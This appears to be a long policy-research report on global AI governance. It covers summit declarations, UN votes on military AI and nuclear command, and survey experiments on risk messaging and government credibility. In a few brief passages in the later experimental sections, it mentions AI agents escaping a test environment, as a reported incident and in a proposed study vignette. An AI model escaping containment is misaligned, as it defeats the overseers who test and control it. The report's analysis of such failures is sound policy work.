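In Paris in February 2025, 58 countries signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The signatories included China, France and India, but not the United States or Britain. They wanted wider access to AI, a less concentrated market, and technology that was sustainable for people and the planet. They supported an observatory, led by the International Energy Agency, to track AI's energy use. They praised the safety work of the earlier summits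 and promised to keep addressing AI's risks to reliable information, but they named no catastrophic danger and did not mention the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul.

Britain said that the Paris text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with the harder questions of national security. Some observers suspected that Britain was aligning itself with Washington, which the government denied. The American reason must be inferred mostly from Vance's speech at the summit, in which he attacked excessive regulation. If both governments meant what they said, they refused to sign for different reasons, which a table of signatures would not show.

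A year later, the words "risk", "harm", "safety" and "human rights" no longer appeared in the New Delhi declaration. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries that endorsed it, including the United States, China, Russia, Britain and Israel, along with the EU and a UN agricultural fund. In the declaration, governments "take note" six times, use the word "voluntary" ten times, and commit only to advancing "shared aspirations". A short passage describes security as a foundation for trust and economic benefit, and recognises the importance of voluntary, industry-led measures.

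The declaration appeared a day later than expected, according to Fortune (2026), but the delay brought few changes to the wording. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft circulated among EU governments nine days before the summit, is almost identical to the final text. That draft had already been revised, so someone may have removed stronger language earlier.

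| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mention of catastrophic harm | Fourth paragraph | Second paragraph on safety, as "severe risks" | None | None |
| What comes before it | Opportunities, then present harms | Preamble, then the full range of AI risks | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Treatment of present harms | Bias, privacy and fairness, as urgent issues | General principles | Information, jobs, inequality, energy use | None |
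| Strongest wording on risk | "Resolve" to cooperate | "Plan" to set thresholds | Promise to keep addressing risks to information | "Recognize" the importance of security |
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund |
| Notable absences | Russia | China, Brazil | United States, Britain | None among the main AI powers |

### What replaced catastrophe

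Catastrophic risk did become less prominent in the summit texts, but only after Seoul. The displacement claim implies that present harms should then have received more attention. The Paris text partly supports this, since its signatories discussed jobs, the environment and market power. But in New Delhi, governments dropped both present harms and catastrophic risk and wrote about access, growth, skills and energy, which does not support the claim.

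This is a weak test of the claim, because the host and the membership changed each time. The number of countries that signed rose from 28 at Bletchley to 90 in New Delhi, and a text that Iran, Israel, Russia and Ukraine can all endorse will probably leave out a good deal. France and India, however, signed all four texts. France signed a warning of catastrophe in 2023 and a text that does not mention risk in February 2026. Seven months later, it raised the dangers of advanced AI at the Security Council. France evidently still considered the danger serious but had accepted that New Delhi was not the place to raise it.

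American conduct also shows that signing a weak text can mean little. The Trump administration refused to sign the Paris statement but endorsed the New Delhi one, while rejecting global governance of AI throughout. It could endorse the New Delhi declaration without changing its position because the text called for no action on its part.

### Military AI at the General Assembly

Armed forces already use AI to identify targets, as Pakistan reminded other governments in October 2026, and some of the worst possible AI accidents would also be military. Debates about weapons therefore cover both present use and future catastrophe, and at the UN they end in recorded votes. The General Assembly's First Committee, where every member state can discuss disarmament, votes on a draft resolution each autumn, and the full Assembly votes on it again in December. The two totals usually differ slightly because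 different delegations are absent.

The UN General Assembly passed Resolution 79/239, on AI in the military domain, in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. The Netherlands and South Korea proposed it, and Russia and North Korea voted against it. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life, from design to use, and asked the Secretary-General to collect countries' views on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons, but it did not ban anything.

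The two sponsors proposed a follow-up resolution in 2025. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs says it called for three days of informal talks in Geneva and a written summary. The Assembly passed it by 167 votes to 5, according to a United Nations press release. The United States, which had voted yes in 2024, joined Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in voting no. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation as saying that the text risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance.

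A three-day meeting is far less than a global regulator, so the United States was objecting to what the meeting might lead to. Its objection, like the shift from Harris's speech to Vance's, came after a change of administration.

*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the June 2026 talks as the first gathering on the subject under UN auspices. In October, the UN announced a further initiative in response to what ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) called dire concerns about the threat to humanity. The United States replied in the First Committee that the UN was not the right place to discuss "superintelligence" in the military domain, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. The process had therefore continued despite the American no vote, but had yet to produce a rule.

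Austria has sponsored a separate series of resolutions on autonomous weapons. The 2023 text stressed that governments urgently needed to respond to the problems these weapons raise, and asked the Secretary-General for a report. According to the United Nations, the First Committee approved it by 164 votes to 5, after 11 votes on its provisions. India and Russia voted against it, and China and Israel abstained.

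A year later only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted no. India now abstained, alongside China and Israel, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). The final count was 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2024). By Stop Killer Robots' count, support in the committee fell to 156 in November 2025 and recovered to 163 in autumn 2026 (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

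| Subject | Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | First Committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| Autonomous weapons | First Committee, 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| Autonomous weapons | Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| Autonomous weapons | First Committee, 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| Military AI in general | Assembly, December 2024 | 159 | 2 | 5 |
| Military AI in general | First Committee, 2025 | 163 | 5 | 5 |
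| AI in nuclear command | First Committee, 2025 | 115 | 8 | 44 |
| AI in nuclear command | Assembly, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 |

The committee's support for the autonomous weapons text stayed within a range of eight votes from 2023 to 2025, even though the technology and the wars in which armies use it changed a great deal. Most governments seem to repeat the same position each year. A change in a large country's position, such as India's in 2024 or that of the United States on military AI in 2025, is more informative than the total number of votes.

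### The vote on nuclear command

In 2025, Mexico proposed a resolution on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. It is the military text most relevant to catastrophic risk, because a false alarm or a faulty order in such a system could start a nuclear war. Governments that voted for it demanded that humans keep "control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications until nuclear weapons no longer exist.

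Support was much lower than for the general text on military AI. The committee voted 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows UN debates. The Assembly voted 118 to 9. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: Britain, France, Israel (which has never confirmed having them), North Korea, Russia and the United States. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted no.

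These governments have publicly opposed letting machines launch nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States pledged together in 2022 to keep humans in control of every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control that decision. Mexico's text goes further than either promise, because it covers whole systems, including communications, and presents the abolition of nuclear weapons as a goal. A government that accepts human control of the launch decision could still object to both points, or to the UN having any say over its arsenal.

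Even so, the no votes were damaging. Britain asks other countries to take the dangers of frontier AI seriously, yet it voted against this text alongside Russia and North Korea. Reaching Critical Will treated the opposition of nuclear-armed states and some of their allies as a sign of grave danger. The vote also counts against the idea that a good record at home predicts restraint abroad. France applies the EU's AI law and Britain has a respected institute for testing frontier models, but both voted as most nuclear powers did.

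"Not against" in the next table means that the country voted yes, abstained or was absent.

| Country | Autonomous weapons, committee 2023 | Autonomous weapons, Assembly 2024 | Military AI, Assembly 2025 | Nuclear command, Assembly 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Russia | No | No | No | No |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Not against | Not against |
| Israel | Abstained | Abstained | No | No |
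| Britain | Yes | Yes | Not against | No |
| India | No | Abstained | Yes | Not against |

Russia is the most consistent of the six. It told the Security Council in 2026 that reducing AI's risks meant first ensuring human control, but it voted against all four texts. The statement and the votes both fit its view that each state should set its own controls, but they also leave other governments with no way to check whether Russia applies any.

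### The same dispute under a consensus rule

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus in Geneva, so the majority that Austria can assemble in New York is not enough there. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 states had agreed a text on autonomous weapons in September 2026, under Dutch chairmanship. The parties then met in November to decide what to do with it. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reported that Guterres urged them by video to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

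At UN talks, about 100 countries wanted rules on weapons with little or no human oversight, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed a binding commitment. Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The delegates agreed to work towards an accord by 2028 but left open whether it would be binding.

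Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while acknowledging that others might view it less favourably. In Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026), Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International says that governments had put the problem off for two more years. Nakamitsu has a point, since governments that oppose a treaty have at least agreed to help draft a document, but the agreement does not show that they changed their positions. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the "watered-down" text to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

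Read alone, the Geneva document hides the size of the majority, because it makes 128 states appear to share one mild position. The votes in New York show that majority but make a treaty seem close, even though a treaty without the main arms producers would not cover many of the most advanced weapons.

### The summits on responsible military AI

The REAIM summits have no consensus rule, so a host can publish a text without every country's endorsement. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action at The Hague in February 2023. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only about 35 of the 85 countries present signed, including Britain but not the United States or China.

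The first text called for little more than responsible use and further discussion. The Blueprint covered more specific dangers, including AI that helps terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction, and stressed that humans must stay in control of nuclear use. China refused to sign it, but Xi accepted the principle of human control in his meeting with Biden two months later, so that principle was probably not the reason for the refusal. Beijing may have disliked another part of the Blueprint, or preferred to make the promise to Washington rather than to a conference of American allies and partners. When a government declines to sign a declaration, outsiders often cannot tell which part of the text led to the decision.

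The fall from about 60 signatories to 35 is easier to interpret than the growth of the civilian summits, because the texts became more detailed as support shrank. The loss of American support probably also gave other governments less reason to sign. Yet the Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two summits, built on them by twice taking the subject to the General Assembly, where they won at least 159 votes each time. Middle-sized countries can evidently set an agenda on military AI, but they have not brought the largest military powers under a common rule. The next summit is due in Nairobi in April 2027.

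### India's words, votes and weapons

India has explained its position in enough detail to compare its statements with its votes and reported actions. On 19 October 2026, Manish Tewari, a member of parliament speaking for India, told the First Committee that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions". He said that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). He also said India was ready to turn its policy of never using nuclear weapons first into a multilateral legal arrangement.

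India has voted more cautiously. It opposed the autonomous weapons resolution in 2023 and abstained in 2024. In 2025 it voted for the military AI resolution as a whole but abstained on two of its paragraphs. India says in *India's Explanations of Vote* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2025) that humanitarian law, the body of rules for war, governs armed conflict, and that it does not accept obligations under human-rights law there. It adds that human-rights law is outside the committee's subject.

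Humanitarian law lets soldiers kill enemy fighters and limits the harm they may do to civilians. Human-rights law protects each person's life more strictly and can give victims a route to a court or a UN body. India was therefore objecting to a source of legal duties. Its abstentions show that it wants outsiders to have fewer legal grounds for challenging how it uses autonomous weapons, but they are not evidence that it wants weapons without human control.

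Evidence about use is thinner and comes partly from an adversary. Human Rights Watch (2024) names India among countries investing heavily in military AI, including autonomous weapons for land, sea and air, but this doesn't show that India has used such weapons. Pakistan's defence minister spoke to the Security Council in 2025 about autonomous weapons in that May's conflict with India. Pakistan's army had said during the conflict that India was sending Israeli-made Harop drones, which can circle over an area until they find a radar and then dive onto it. The manufacturer says that a human operator can supervise the drone and call off its attack. Knowing whether anyone supervised the drones in May 2025 would settle whether India used them autonomously, but only the Indian armed forces are likely to know.

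India's statements, votes and reported conduct do not clearly contradict each other, because they concern different weapons. Its clearest promise is about nuclear launch decisions, which no country is known to have handed to a machine, so India gives up little by making it. India has made weaker promises and accepted fewer duties on conventional weapons, which it may already use with some autonomy. A foreign official could reasonably believe what Tewari said about nuclear weapons but could not infer from it how India will use drones.

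### Blocs, wording and the choice of forum

Many countries decide together whether to sign a declaration, so the number of signatures overstates the number of separate judgements. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that all delegations had approved the EU's endorsement of the Paris statement by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened, so nothing said there could have influenced the decision. All 27 EU members are also among the 90 countries on the New Delhi list, which means nearly a third of those countries belong to one bloc with a common position.

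Members of a bloc are less likely to vote together when their own security is at stake. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania abstained on a 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons, although Austria, another EU member, had written it. Ukraine abstained as well. All six are close to Russia or at war with it, and may not want to give up a weapon that Russia would keep. Outsiders can probably learn more from these abstentions than from the six countries' signatures in New Delhi, because abstaining meant breaking with many of their partners.

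Governments may also vote no because they dislike the forum. On 25 November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economics and development, approved a draft on the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the European Union had objected, probably for different reasons, since their records at home show that they disagree about regulation.

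## Experiments on how audiences react

The displacement claim is partly about psychology, and researchers can test that part with an experiment. They randomly assign people to read warnings of catastrophe or to read nothing, then ask both groups how much they worry about harms AI already causes. If the claim is right about individuals, those who read the warnings should worry less about these harms than those who didn't.

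Campaigners usually mean more than this. In 2023 an essay in Scientific American complained that AI companies' reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". That complaint is about officials, and an experiment on the general public gives only indirect evidence about them.

### Three experiments on displacement

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest test so far, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples for gender and ideology.

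| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 February 2024 | 21 May 2024 | 13 June 2024 |
| Participants | 3,000 American | 1,500 American, 1,500 British | 4,800 American |
| Main ratings | Capability | Likelihood, impact | Capability, likelihood, impact |

Each study had four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short introductions, each group on one subject: existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

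Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The "capability" question measured how likely they thought AI was to cause, or be able to cause, a given problem. After Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be. In Study 2 they asked separately about the likelihood of each outcome within ten years and its impact if it happened, and in Study 3 they asked all three questions.

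People who read headlines about existential risk rated AI's capability to cause it higher than the control group did, by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 points in Study 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The next table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate risks, which tests whether concern about existential risk displaces concern about immediate ones. The intervals are approximate and come from the published estimates and P values. Where the published P value rounds to zero, the table gives the widest interval consistent with it.

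| Study and measure | Scale | Change in rating of immediate risks | 95% interval | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, capability | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.05 to 0.31 | Below 0.01 |
| 2, likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 to 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 2, impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | −0.71 to −0.13 | 0.051 |
| 3, capability | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 to 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 3, capability | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | −0.11 to 0.39 | 0.56 |
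| 3, likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | −0.18 to 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 3, impact | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | −0.18 to 0.40 | 0.67 |

The P values need adjusting because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, 69 tests would produce three or four false positives on average even if the headlines had no effect. The intervals are not adjusted, so some exclude zero even though the adjusted P value is high.

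Only one of the seven estimates points towards displacement. In Study 2, people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, though the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Study 3, which had more participants and had each of them rate every statement instead of one per category, did not find the same drop. But Study 3 included no British participants, so it could not show whether the drop in Study 2 was real among British people.

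Concern about present harms therefore held steady. The Study 3 data are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scales, which is stronger evidence than merely failing to find an effect. Participants in all groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones but about equally serious if they happened. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded cautiously that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce attention to present ones.

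*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the existential headlines clearly increased concern about immediate risks, but after adjustment only Study 1 gives firm support for an increase. A commenter on the post pointed out that whether talk of present harms reduces concern about catastrophe needs a separate test.

### Why ministers may differ from survey participants

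Participants in these experiments did not have to prioritize one risk over another. They could rate both extinction and biased hiring software at 9 out of 10, but a minister who moves staff to one problem takes them from another. Suppose a regulator has 20 people working on discrimination by AI and sends eight of them to a new unit that tests frontier models. It then has 40% fewer people working on discrimination, even if all 20 are as worried about it as before.

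The results weaken the case for one way displacement might happen. If warnings of catastrophe made voters care less about benefit errors, ministers could safely neglect those errors, but Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that warnings affect voters this way. Ministers also respond to companies, scientists, allies and each other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human, therefore treats the finding as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

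*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes what it would take to prove the wider claim. In one version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which then distract people from present harms. The first step could fail because ChatGPT's success may have caused both the investment and the worry, and the second because more investment does not have to take anything away from work on present harms. The paper considers another mechanism more plausible, in which technology executives resist regulation while promoting self-regulation.

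Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, once made the distraction argument but has since withdrawn it. In remarks quoted in the LessWrong post, he distinguishes individual opinion, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, from the coalitions of campaigners that influence policy. He thinks the coalitions have not harmed each other either, and cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as a case where both those worried about catastrophe and those worried about ethics gained. One order can't settle this, because nobody knows what it would have contained if fewer people had been talking about catastrophe.

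Researchers could get closer to the answer by asking civil servants to read either a warning of catastrophe or a neutral text, and then to divide 100 staff among frontier testing, discrimination, fraud and child protection. If those who read the warning assigned fewer staff to discrimination, that would show displacement under a fixed budget, though only in a hypothetical allocation. To study real budgets, researchers would still have to compare countries over several years and track laws and penalties as well.

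### Which warnings make people act

People can believe a danger is real without acting on it, and campaigners need them to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

The researchers wrote 18 messages of similar length, three for each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from giving every message a high mark. On average, each respondent saw every message about three times and every theme about ten times.

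Of the six themes, jobs ranked first and children second. The three messages about children had the most similar scores, so their exact wording seems to have made little difference. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-last in most demographic groups, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The low scores for existential messages are limited evidence that warnings of catastrophe fail to persuade people. Weapons of mass destruction made with AI's help are also a catastrophic risk, and the researchers scored them separately. A government that warns of an engineered pandemic may do better with the public than one that warns of machines taking over. The method also gives only relative scores, so one of the 18 messages would come last even if all of them would persuade people to sign a petition. Without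 a control group, nobody can tell whether the existential messages persuaded people a little, had no effect, or put them off.

The researchers also did not count petitions or letters. People in their focus groups cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely connected the danger to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This casts doubt on whether the winning theme would lead to political action. Messages about children may be the safer choice, since the researchers describe children's safety as a concern of both American parties.

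The paper has an openly political aim. Two of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI. The other two work for Blue State, a communications agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They start from the view that the public should be mobilised, and they want rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* says their approach "creates the conditions for successful regulatory change". The paper acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence for its psychological explanations, such as the idea that people avoid reminders of death.

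Trippenbach and colleagues' strategy reverses the displacement claim. They hope that anger about a child harmed by a chatbot will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which could later apply to the most dangerous models. An essay in Noema likewise argued that work on tangible problems can also reduce existential risk. The researchers accept that their plan could produce only age limits and content warnings. Its success depends on legislators, whom they did not study.

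The test is of limited use to a government speaking abroad, because foreign diplomats do not sign petitions and Americans who find a message compelling are not judging whether the government behind it is sincere. To study credibility, researchers have to tell participants who is speaking and how that speaker has behaved.

### What happens when the accused answers back

Governments often reply to criticism by pointing out that the critic has done the same thing. Researchers can use this reply, known as whataboutism, to measure how much appearing hypocritical harms a government. In August and September 2021, political scientists had 2,452 American adults read about two invented events set in 2027. In one, a foreign government mistreats refugees, and in the other it secretly funds a candidate in a French election. In both, the United States condemns the behaviour and threatens punishment.

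The foreign government was Russia, Turkey or Germany, chosen at random. It then declined to comment, denied wrongdoing, or accused the United States of double standards. The accusation cited similar American conduct that was recent, similar conduct from several decades ago, or unrelated conduct (the torture of terrorism suspects). The table shows the effects relative to the version in which the government declined to comment.

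| American conduct that the accused government cited | Approval of the US response | Support for sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Similar and recent | Down 18 points | Down 10 points |
| Similar but decades old | Down 13 points | Down 9 points |
| Unrelated | Down 7 points | No clear change |

The accuser's identity made little difference. Approval fell by 21 points when Russia made the accusation and by 22 when Germany did, though the effects were smaller for Turkey. The researchers also asked participants whether American criticism reflected a genuine commitment to democracy or human rights. They estimated that loss of belief in that commitment accounted for nearly a third of the fall in approval. This estimate is less certain than the fall itself, because the researchers could randomise only what participants read, not what they came to believe.

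A follow-up in January 2022, with 3,200 American adults, included US government responses to the charge. In the election case, none of the responses tested reduced the damage to approval, whether the government dismissed the charge, admitted fault and promised to do better, or said it had interfered to protect democracy. In the refugee case, dismissing the charge again failed, but admitting past problems and claiming to have acted on them reduced the damage by 11 points. Describing America's wider record of helping refugees reduced it by 8 points.

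These numbers are limited evidence about AI diplomacy for two reasons. The participants were Americans judging their own government, so the lost support was at home. They also read that independent fact-checkers had confirmed each accusation, whereas an audience at the UN usually hears a charge and a denial and has to decide which to believe. The experiments therefore show that proven hypocrisy can reduce a government's support among its own voters, but not whether it would also reduce support among foreigners.

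The effect of similarity is probably the most useful result for AI. If a government warns about loss of control, a rival may do it little damage by pointing out that it wrongly cut off welfare payments, because that is a different kind of failure. If one of the government's own companies has just let a swarm of agents escape a test environment, the failure is both similar and recent. On this evidence, a critic of American claims about safe frontier AI would do better to cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face than a biased hiring tool. The reverse should hold for a government that lectures others about discrimination.

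In the preliminary paper *Can Public Diplomacy Repair Reputation?*, Strange, Wang and Wang (2025) surveyed over 5,000 people in Indonesia and Kenya about Chinese-sponsored railways and the charge that China uses such projects to trap countries in debt. Some participants read a Chinese reply that blamed hostile critics, others read one that changed the subject to the project's benefits, and others read one that tacitly accepted the problem and described what China had learned. The rest got no reply from China.

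The replies did little to repair the damage. In Indonesia, Chinese messages raised support for the railway in a household survey, and in an online survey with videos, both the blaming reply and the learning reply reduced the belief that China sets debt traps on purpose. None of the three replies had any effect in Kenya, perhaps because Kenyans already liked their railway. People in both countries did not consistently change their minds about China's responsibility for the national debt. A government that tries to explain away a bad record on AI might face the same difficulty, particularly with people who already have a view of it.

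Bad records may also influence audiences more than good ones. In survey experiments on trade with 4,181 people in the United States and China, participants reacted more strongly to a partner's past bad behaviour than to its past good behaviour, and stories about broken promises made the partner seem less trustworthy. If people react the same way to AI policy, one exposed failure could reduce a government's credibility more than a well-enforced law raises it.

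### Experiments on AI policy

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied a government's record on AI and then measured whether foreigners believed its warnings. The closest is a conjoint experiment that Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran in seven countries, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. Participants judged packages whose features varied at random, which showed how much each feature mattered to them. They generally preferred safety to innovation, public rules to self-regulation by companies, and international approaches to national ones.

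The packages described ways of regulating AI, not how any government had behaved. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, participants did say beforehand whether their country should work with others on global problems even if it would lose some sovereignty. Their preferences among the packages could encourage a government calling for international rules, but they do not show that people would trust that government to keep such rules.

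Surveys come closer to measuring trust, though they cannot isolate its cause. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI. Someone who trusts the EU on this may admire its AI law, or may simply like the EU. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance* (Li, 2026) finds that trust divides along lines of geopolitical rivalry, although people who think AI benefits society and who favour international cooperation trust more governments, including rivals. A rival government's record on AI may therefore do little to change opinions of it.

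### An experiment that would test the question directly

Researchers could recruit diplomats who work on AI at the UN in New York and Geneva and have them all read the same short speech, in which a government warns that frontier AI might escape human control and asks for binding rules. Each diplomat would also read a randomly assigned version of a paragraph about that government's record of governing AI at home.

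| Version | What the diplomat reads about the record |
|---|---|
| No information | Nothing |
| Enforced law | The government has an AI law and recently fined one of its largest technology companies under it |
| No law | The government has no AI law and has never penalised a company for harm done by AI |
| Admitted failure | The government has the same law and imposed the same fine, but admits that faulty software wrongly stopped 4,000 families' benefits, which it has since repaid |

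The version without information is needed as a baseline because diplomats already make assumptions about other governments. Without it, a gap between the "enforced law" and "no law" versions could mean that having a law makes diplomats more likely to believe a government, that lacking one makes them less likely to, or both. The "admitted failure" version repeats the law and the fine so that it differs from the "enforced law" version only in the failure, its admission and the repayment. A further version, in which outsiders exposed the same failure and the government denied it, would show whether honesty reduces the damage.

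Diplomats would then answer two sets of questions. To measure credibility, the first set would cover whether the government believes its own warning and whether it would let foreign inspectors into its own AI companies. To measure influence, the second would cover whether the diplomat would advise their capital to support a resolution based on the speech. If an enforced law improved only the first set of answers, it would have made the government more credible without making it more influential.

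The failure that participants read about concerns welfare benefits, and the American experiments suggest that a failure closer to the warning's subject would reduce belief in the warning more. Half of the diplomats in that version could instead read that a company's AI agents had escaped a test while the national regulator did nothing. If only this second failure made diplomats less likely to believe the warning, governments could neglect welfare algorithms without losing credibility on frontier AI.

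Finding enough diplomats would be hard. If half of those reading one version believed the warning, researchers would need about 385 people per version, or 1,540 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference. About 115 per version would be enough to detect a difference of 18 points, which is how far Americans' approval fell when the accusation concerned similar and recent conduct. Researchers could recruit fewer people if each diplomat judged several governments with randomly varied records, but diplomats who see several versions may guess the study's purpose.

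Naming real governments would let diplomats' existing views of them affect the answers, including the rivalries that Li describes. But even if the government is unnamed, a diplomat who reads about an enforced AI law may picture the European Union and answer accordingly. The researchers could randomly assign each diplomat a description of the government as a partner or a rival of the diplomat's country, and ask at the end which country the diplomat had in mind.

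Before the diplomats read the speech, researchers should also ask them what they know about real governments' AI laws, fines and failures. An experiment shows participants a record they might never have looked up. If few diplomats could name a single penalty under another country's AI law, researchers could learn little from even a large effect about how those diplomats react to speeches in the Security Council.

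## Country comparisons of capacity and influence

If a good record of governing AI brings influence, governments with one should achieve more at the UN than similar governments without one. Researchers could test this using public documents alone. No published study appears to have done so, partly because no dataset covers every government's AI fines, admitted failures and compensation payments. Researchers instead rely on indices, which combine many statistics into one score for each country. Most of these indices measure how ready a country is to use AI.

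### What the indices count

Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes the Government AI Readiness Index, which scores how well a government could use AI to benefit its public. The 2025 edition covers 195 countries and has 69 indicators under six headings: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public-sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. According to the bank Credit Libanais, the governance heading assesses whether a government has clear principles that it uses to shape how AI develops. That description does not require a record of enforcement, such as fines against companies.

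The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* covers 174 countries as of 2023. It combines measures of digital infrastructure, skills and labour policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Some of its data come from perception surveys, so the scores partly reflect opinion. The UN's E-Government Development Index scores online public services, telecommunications and human capacity, but not AI. Denmark, Estonia and Singapore led the 2024 edition, according to the United Nations' *Denmark, Estonia and Singapore top the 2024 UN E-government ranking* (2024).

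The Global Index on Responsible AI comes closest to measuring governments' record of governing AI at home. Its second edition, released in July 2026, compares 135 countries using a network of regional experts, according to African Wireless Comms (2026). The main finding is that laws, strategies and international commitments are spreading faster than the institutions and enforcement tools needed to protect human rights, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. The first edition, the center's *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (2024), found the same problem, concluding that "AI governance does not translate into responsible AI".

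| Index | Edition | Countries | Closest it comes to a governance record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI Readiness Index | 2025 | 195 | Clear principles for AI |
| IMF AI Preparedness Index | 2023 data | 174 | A component on regulation and ethics |
| UN E-Government Development Index | 2024 | 193 | None |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | 2026 | 135 | Oversight, enforcement tools and redress |

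The choice of index can change which country appears to lead. Egypt ranks first in Africa and 51st in the world for government AI readiness. It shares a perfect score of 100 for policy capacity with Britain, Serbia and Australia, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness*. On responsible AI, Nigeria ranks first in Africa and 38th in the world, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria’s Progress*. Iluobe and Selvan graded Egypt's strategy low on safety and Nigeria's high, which fits the second ranking better. But Nigeria's rank is based partly on commitments in its 2025 national strategy, so even this index partly reflects promises.

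Comparing readiness scores across years is also risky. Egypt rose 14 places between the 2024 and 2025 editions, although its score rose by only 1.9 points. In the same year, Oxford Insights replaced its index of 40 indicators under three headings (Tashkent Times, 2025) with the present one, so some of Egypt's rise may come from the new method.

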